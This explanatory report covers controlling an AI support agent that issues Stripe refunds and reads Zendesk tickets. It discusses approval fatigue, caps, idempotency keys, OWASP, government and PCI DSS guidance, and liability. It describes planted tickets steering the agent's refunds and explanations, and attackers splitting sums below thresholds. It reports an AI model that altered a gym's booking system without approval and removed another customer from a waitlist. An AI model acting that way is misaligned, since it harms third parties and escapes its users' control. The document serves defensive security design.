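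Reviewers of real code show a weaker version of the same trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's code, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points over time. Across all agents, 65% of the reviewers whose approval rates changed noticeably became more lenient and 35% became stricter. Better code might explain some of the rise, but reviewers also put less effort into their comments.

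The evidence closest to a support team's situation is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money and sending messages. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action.

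People asked to approve every action still let through about 40% of the seven unwanted ones. The group with standing rules saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but let through about 60%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved most of the unwanted actions when the prompts appeared. Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful, though the groups differed in several ways and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

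The shop's reviewers have some advantages over a programmer. They see at most 40 requests a day instead of dozens or hundreds, each request shows a plain dollar amount, and they don't have a half-finished program waiting for their answer. But a false claim about a broken lamp looks exactly like a true one. None of these studies tested people who approve refunds. The shop could test its reviewers by occasionally adding an improper refund request for an order it placed itself, so that a wrong approval loses no money.

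The information shown to reviewers also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that people asked to allow an action without any context are essentially guessing. A useful request to approve a refund would show the customer's message, the order, the amount and any earlier refunds.

The agent's explanation is less useful and may do harm. Stripe lets the shop's software attach a justification to an approval request, and a ticket that has misled the agent can shape what the agent writes there. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The facts in the request should come from the shop's records, and the agent's explanation should be labeled as the agent's.

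Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* shows how to add an approval step with software from Portia AI. An agent compares a refund request with a written policy, and ordinary code then pauses the refund until a person types "y". A call to a tool named create_refund triggers the pause, but Stripe's MCP server now issues refunds through its general write tool, so anyone who copies the example should check that the pause still works.

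### Small sums and slow losses

Anyone who knows the approval threshold can try to stay under it. If the shop reviews refunds over $75, an attacker who wants $90 can ask for $45 twice. The shop should apply the threshold to the total refunded on a charge, or to one customer over a month. In Mohammadi's simulation, an attacker moved $1.5 million past separate limits by splitting it into small orders. With a shared budget, only $459,000 got through, however finely the attacker divided the money.

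A daily cap has a similar weakness, because misuse can continue below it. Suppose the shop normally refunds $2,000 a day, and its agent tries to please reviewers by issuing an extra $2,000. A $3,000 daily cap would reduce the extra refunds to about $1,000 a day, but they would still cost $14,000 over two weeks. Adding a weekly cap of $16,000, which is $2,000 above the normal weekly total, would limit the excess to $2,000 a week instead of $7,000.

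The shop can't use caps to distinguish misuse below that level from an ordinary busy week. It would have to check a sample of refunds against their tickets.

### Retries that pay twice

An agent can refund a customer twice even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a customer is owed $20 for one item in a $600 order. Stripe issues the refund, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent sees an error and tries again, so the customer gets $40. A full refund can't be paid twice this way, because Stripe won't return more than the original charge.

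The remedy is an idempotency key, a label the caller attaches to a request so the server can recognize a repeat. If a second request arrives with the same key and the same details, Stripe returns the first result and doesn't pay again. If the key is the same but the details differ, it returns an error. Stripe accepts these keys on every request that creates something, including refunds.

The broker should create the key, for example from the ticket number and the item, and use the same key for every attempt. Stripe's libraries can generate keys automatically, but these may protect only the library's own retries. If the model calls the refund tool again, the library could treat the call as a new refund and give it a new key.

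Stripe may delete an idempotency key after 24 hours, after which it treats a repeated request as new. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises businesses to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened to the original request. In this example, the shop would look up the charge and check whether a $20 refund already exists.

Approvals can cause duplicate refunds too. An agent that receives Stripe's approval error might try again and open a second request for the same refund. Or an employee might tire of waiting and refund the customer by hand, and a reviewer might then approve the original request a week later. The broker should keep one record per refund, and reviewers should see any earlier payment before they approve.

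Zendesk also accepts idempotency keys when software creates a ticket. It doesn't describe the same protection for replies, so the agent's software should record each reply it sends and check that record before trying again.

### When limits stop genuine refunds

If a supplier ships 200 faulty lamps at $48 each, the shop owes its customers $9,600 in refunds. Under a $3,000 daily cap, the last customers would wait until the fourth day for their refunds. An attacker could also use up the cap and leave the shop unable to pay anyone else. In Mohammadi's simulation, a shared budget equal to the company's tolerance let through only 14% of the purchases in the sudden burst, and some of the blocked purchases may have been worth making.

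The shop should send refunds above the cap to an employee instead of refusing them. Mohammadi counts specially approved actions against a separate allowance, which leaves the ordinary budget unchanged. For the faulty lamps, a manager could approve a one-time allowance of $9,600 that covers only that product and lasts a week. Raising the daily cap to $10,000 would be simpler, but somebody would have to remember to lower it again.

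### Limits on reading and replying

Copied tickets and mistaken replies can't be taken back, so the helpdesk needs business limits as well. On the Enterprise plan, an agent that requested one ticket at a time could read a year's 146,000 tickets in about three and a half hours. Zendesk's incremental exports allow 10 requests a minute, so if the agent's role allowed exports and each request returned 1,000 tickets, it could copy the whole year in 15 minutes.

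The refund calculation also works for tickets. If the shop's 400 tickets arrive over eight hours, the agent needs to open about 50 an hour. A limit of 60 an hour would cap the loss at 360 tickets over six hours. The broker has to count distinct tickets, not requests, because the agent may need several requests to answer one customer. Any earlier tickets the agent looks up for that customer should also count toward the limit.

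Replies need a lower limit than Zendesk's 100 updates a minute, which would allow 6,000 replies an hour. The agent might tell hundreds of customers that the shop is giving everyone a refund, and the shop would have to honor the promise or disappoint them. At 60 replies an hour, an employee who noticed within ten minutes could stop the agent after it had told about ten customers. The broker could also pause the agent if it sent nearly the same text to several people who had asked about different things.

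The broker should block bulk updates altogether, because a support agent answers one customer at a time and doesn't need them. One call to Zendesk's API can change up to 100 tickets, according to the script *Update Many Tickets* (hugo697, 2023). Zendesk lets an account have 30 bulk jobs queued or running at once, so an agent could have changes to 3,000 tickets under way before anyone noticed.

Zendesk's scopes and roles can't set these hourly limits, so the limits don't apply to someone who steals the token and bypasses the broker. Zendesk offers an access log of the data each staff user has viewed in the last 90 days. The shop could compare this log with the broker's records each day to spot tickets that someone had read with the agent's token without going through the broker.

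## What does industry guidance ask for?

Security organizations and governments recommend many of the controls described so far, but most of their guidance on AI agents is voluntary. The main mandatory standard for the household goods shop is PCI DSS, the card industry's data security standard, which merchants agree to follow when they sign up to take cards. It protects card data but doesn't limit how much an agent may refund.

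### OWASP on tools, permissions and autonomy

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security advice, calls the shop's problem "excessive agency". OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output do damage, whether the cause is a planted instruction, an honest mistake or something else.

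OWASP traces the weakness to tools with functions the job doesn't need, permissions that are too broad in the connected system, and high-impact actions that nobody independently checks. A shop that restricts its Stripe key can still give the model tools with unneeded functions. OWASP advises against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command, when a specific tool would do. Stripe's general write tool is open-ended. The shop could instead give the model a tool that can only request a refund, and let the broker call Stripe.

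OWASP also recommends that the connected system, not the model, decide whether to allow each action. It lists logging and rate limits separately, as measures that limit the damage from excessive agency but don't prevent it. The shop's limit of 10 refunds an hour is one such measure, since the first improper refund still goes out.

OWASP published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on August 4, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, describes two other entries relevant to the shop. Under one, developers should assume that outsiders can discover anything in the model's context, which rules out keeping a key in the prompt. Under the other, they should use spending caps and circuit breakers, but these limit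 the cost of running the model, not the money it pays out.

In December 2025, OWASP also published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers models that act through tools. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, another vendor's summary, describes the entry on identity and privilege abuse and recommends credentials that are limited to one task and expire, with authorization for each action. Neither Stripe's nor Zendesk's ordinary credentials are this narrow, so the shop would need its own checking software to follow this advice. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard is meant to help companies enforce such controls while an agent runs.

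### Government guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is joint guidance from six security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The American agencies are the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026). The six agencies released the guidance on May 1, 2026, as practical advice with no legal force of its own.

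The Australian Signals Directorate's summary (2026) advises organizations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks, with strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies also want people to keep approving high-impact actions. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, agents should ideally do only low-risk, non-sensitive work.

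If read strictly, that last recommendation would rule out the shop's agent, because tickets contain personal data. Standing access to 146,000 old tickets is not low-risk, even if a $48 refund is. The advice to start small is easier to follow. The shop could begin with an agent that drafts replies, then let it issue refunds up to $25, and raise the limit only after employees have compared a few weeks of refunds with the corresponding tickets.

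In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) connected the guidance to a news report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system without approval so it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The directorate cites the case as an example of an agent achieving a goal in a way its user didn't approve. It is also a permissions failure, since an assistant acting for one customer shouldn't have been able to change another customer's place on the list.

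*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a project to show how existing standards such as OAuth could apply to agents. The draft sets no requirements and consists largely of questions. One question is how a company can decide on an agent's minimum permissions if nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

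The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE) has released a summary of the comments, but it is still inviting feedback and lists no finished guide on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The center plans to start with agents that companies use internally and may consider public-facing agents later, so a shop whose agent answers the public shouldn't wait for the guide.

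### When does PCI DSS cover the agent?

The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) writes PCI DSS, and banks and card brands require it through their contracts with merchants. PCI SSC's *Revised Update to FAQ 1331* (2026) advises merchants to always ask their "Compliance Accepting Entities" how they must demonstrate compliance. For most merchants, that entity is their bank or payment provider. A vendor's assurance that its agent is "PCI compliant" doesn't replace the entity's answer.

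PCI DSS covers systems that store, process or transmit card account data, and systems that could affect the security of that data. The most important part of that data is the full card number. When the shop's agent looks up a charge, Stripe normally returns only the last four digits of that number, so the lookup alone doesn't give the agent card data that PCI DSS protects.

Tickets are a bigger risk because customers sometimes type their full card number into a message. The helpdesk stores the number, the agent's software processes it, and the model provider receives it. All three could fall within the scope of PCI DSS. The shop can keep the number from the agent and the model provider by removing it before the agent reads the ticket. But the helpdesk will already have received it, so the shop still has to delete it there.

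Companies can protect card numbers in several ways, which differ in how much they help:

| Method | What happens to the number | Does it keep the agent's systems out of scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | A screen hides some digits, but the full number stays in storage | Only if the agent can't obtain the stored number |
| Truncation | Software permanently removes some digits | Usually, if the agent has no route to the full number |
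| Tokenization | A substitute value stands in for the number | Usually, if the agent can't exchange the token for the number |

None of these methods helps if the agent runs on the same server as a checkout that handles full card numbers. An attacker who took over the agent could reach the checkout, so the agent's software would be in scope even if it never read a card number.

PCI SSC's *AI Principles*, published on September 11, 2025 (Jamieson, 2025), recommends payment tokens or single-use card numbers to limit an AI system's scope and impact. It suggests truncated card numbers where an agent doesn't need the full number. It also recommends keeping logs detailed enough, where possible, to audit a model's prompts and reasoning. Such a log would store any customer's card number that reaches the prompt, so the shop should remove card numbers before logging anything.

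### PCI rules for the agent's accounts

Alejandro Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, complains that the current version of PCI DSS, published on June 11, 2024, does not address AI agents. PCI SSC says the existing requirements apply anyway. The only "must" in its AI principles is that companies comply with its applicable standards when they deploy AI systems.

Requirement 7 of PCI DSS covers least privilege. It applies to the accounts that software uses as well as to employees' accounts, and it requires companies to review this access periodically. Requirement 8, which covers identification and login, forbids companies to write a system account's password into a script or configuration file if a person could also log in with that account. The shop should follow this rule for Stripe API keys as well as passwords, because the reason for it applies equally to both. A strict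 reader might conclude that the ban doesn't cover API keys, since they aren't login passwords.

The AI principles are more specific about agents, but apart from the one "must" they are only guidance. PCI SSC wants each AI system to have its own credentials, limited to its use, easy to revoke and, where possible, tied to that system so that a thief can't use them elsewhere. It also wants companies to keep other systems' API tokens and credentials away from the AI system. It recommends a planned way to switch the system off, and incident exercises that consider the AI itself becoming a "malicious insider". The shop could simulate an agent issuing improper refunds and time how long an employee takes to stop it.

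### What could an assessor test?

Some recommendations can be checked against a setting or a record. Others, such as "strict privilege controls", only name a principle, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a shop had met it. In the table below, "testable" means an assessor could answer yes or no to whether a recommendation had been met. The rows for the agentic list and the joint guidance are based on the summaries above.

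| Document and status | Permissions | Credentials | Action limits | Approvals | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS (June 2024), contractual | Testable: periodic review of system accounts' access | Testable: no login passwords in scripts | No refund limits | For system changes, not refunds | Testable: logging and monitoring |
| PCI SSC's AI principles (September 2025), voluntary | Principle | Testable: the agent has its own, revocable credentials | Principle: limits on payment tokens | Principle: a responsible human authorizes | Testable: each action leads to the agent and one responsible person |
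| OWASP on excessive agency (2025), voluntary | Testable: the connected system checks each request | Testable: no shared privileged account for one user's work | Principle: rate limits | Principle: approval for high-impact actions | Principle |
| OWASP's agentic list, identity entry (December 2025), voluntary | Testable: authorization for each action | Testable: credentials expire and cover one task | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
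| Joint guidance (May 2026), voluntary | Principle | Principle | Not mentioned | Principle | Principle |
| Booth and colleagues at NIST (February 2026), draft | Question | Question | Not mentioned | Question | Question |

For the shop's agent, an assessor could turn much of this into practical tests:

| Subject | What an assessor could check | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe key | Only "Charges and Refunds" is set to Write | Whether this counts as the minimum, since it also allows new charges |
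| Refund rule | A test refund on another customer's order goes to an employee and never reaches Stripe | Whether the rule treats honest customers fairly |
| Identity | The agent has its own Stripe key and Zendesk user, and an employee can disable both | Whether one person can really answer for 400 tickets a day |
| Approval | An $80 test refund waits for a reviewer | Whether "high impact" should begin at $75 |
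| Logs | Each of 10 sampled refunds leads back to a ticket and a decision | Whether the agent's decision was right |
| Card data | A dummy card number in a test ticket never reaches the model | Whether the filter catches numbers that customers write in unusual ways |

PCI SSC points out that an AI system may give different outputs for the same input. One successful test therefore proves little about the model, but it proves more about the broker, because ordinary software should treat the same forbidden refund the same way every time. An assessor should send test refunds straight to the broker instead of asking the agent to attempt them, because if the agent refuses, the broker's rule isn't tested.

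### Whose identity should the agent use?

PCI SSC and OWASP appear to disagree about whose identity an AI agent should use. PCI SSC recommends that an AI system have its own credentials, while OWASP recommends that an agent working on behalf of a user act in that user's context, with the least privilege necessary. OWASP also warns against a tool that reads one user's documents through an account with access to everyone's.

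If the agent has its own credentials, the shop can recognize it in a log and switch it off without locking out an employee. Running the agent in a user's context keeps it from reaching anything the user couldn't. A delegation token that identifies both the agent and the user can serve both purposes. Booth and colleagues plan to explore how to distinguish agents from people while linking each agent to a user. For refunds, the shop's agent still needs its own identity, because customers can't authorize refunds.

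Surapani and colleagues apply a stricter test. A person should be able to trace each consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions. The shop could meet the first two with good records. The third is harder because, although a customer can appeal a refused refund, the shop can't cancel an ordinary card refund once it has gone out.

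### When does a person have to approve?

OWASP recommends human approval for "high-impact" actions but sets no threshold. Its examples suggest a low threshold. In one example, a person reviews and sends every email that an assistant drafts. If the shop did the same, employees would have to approve 400 replies a day.

PCI SSC's guidance is more flexible. In its example of an AI system that installs software patches, a responsible person could approve the whole activity in advance or each patch separately, depending on a risk analysis. If the shop applied this reasoning to refunds, a manager could give standing approval for refunds up to $75 and have employees review the rest. Stripe's default for agent API keys is much stricter and holds every refund.

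A standing approval for small refunds seems reasonable, given how often reviewers approve things they shouldn't. But it depends on software to enforce the limits, because the manager who gave the approval won't see a bad refund before it is paid.

PCI SSC argues that an AI system shouldn't give management-level approvals because it can't accept responsibility. Under this principle, the shop could have a second model summarize an $80 refund for the reviewer, but shouldn't let that model approve it in a manager's place.

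PCI SSC makes an exception for protective actions, accepting that an AI system may sometimes isolate a system or slow traffic during an attack without waiting for approval. A monitoring model could pause the shop's refunds when it detected suspicious activity. PCI SSC warns that attackers might exploit such powers to cause an outage. In the shop's case, a stranger who learned what triggered the pause could stop refunds for everyone.

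### Who bears the loss?

In a notice last updated on August 14, 2026, Stripe (2026) says that the account holder bears any losses from a compromised API key. This includes losses on connected accounts, which belong to other businesses that use the account holder's platform. Stripe argues that customers control where they store their keys and how they use them, and that even its own employees can't see the keys. The notice supplements Stripe's agreements with its customers, which prevail if the two conflict.

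That argument is strongest when a shop has left an unrestricted key in a public file. It is weaker when the shop has followed all of Stripe's advice, because Stripe decides which permissions exist. The shop can't create a key that only issues refunds or that has a $100 limit. If a thief used the shop's restricted key to test stolen cards, some of the loss would result from a permission the shop didn't want.

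The notice also deals with compromised keys, but it is unclear whether this covers an agent that misuses a key nobody has stolen. A ticket planted by an attacker could make the agent refund three unrelated orders while the key stayed secret. Stripe might treat these refunds as authorized because the shop's own software requested them with a valid key. Either way, the money would already have left the shop's account, and the shop would have to recover it from the customers or the agent's supplier.

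PCI SSC recommends that one person be responsible for an AI system's actions. This establishes who should explain a bad refund, but not who pays for it. A shop that buys its agent should therefore settle in the contract whether the vendor covers improper refunds, including those that involve no stolen key. The shop should also ask its insurer whether the policy counts a refund issued by the shop's own agent as theft.

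### Numbers and evidence

OWASP's entry on excessive agency recommends rate limits but gives no figures. PCI SSC suggests limiting how much, how often and where an AI system can spend with a payment token, and how long the token lasts. It gives no figures either, and calls these limits "beyond the scope of PCI requirements". PCI DSS sets some numbers, such as a 12-month minimum for keeping audit logs, but no maximum refund. The shop has to base its limits of $100 a refund, 10 refunds an hour and $3,000 a day on its own sales and tolerance for loss.

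It is harder to establish whether following the guidance reduces incidents. For its 2026 list, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Both the votes and the incidents supported ranking excessive agency higher, which is a reason to take the risk seriously. But the data don't compare organizations that adopted the recommended controls with those that didn't.

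Incident data are hard to interpret. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have fallen out of the top ten if ranked by incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard against injection that fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That may be right, but attackers may also have easier methods, as they did with Meta's support assistant. Public vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in software products, so a series of improper refunds at a shop would probably never appear in them.

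Some individual controls have better evidence behind them. OWASP's advice to enforce permissions outside the model fits the test by Millstone and colleagues, in which such a check stopped nearly all security failures, though on simulated systems. The evidence for human approval is much weaker, since most of the testers in Anthropic's study let a clearly dangerous command through. Yet OWASP lists both controls among the measures that "can prevent" excessive agency, without indicating which one a shop should rely on more.
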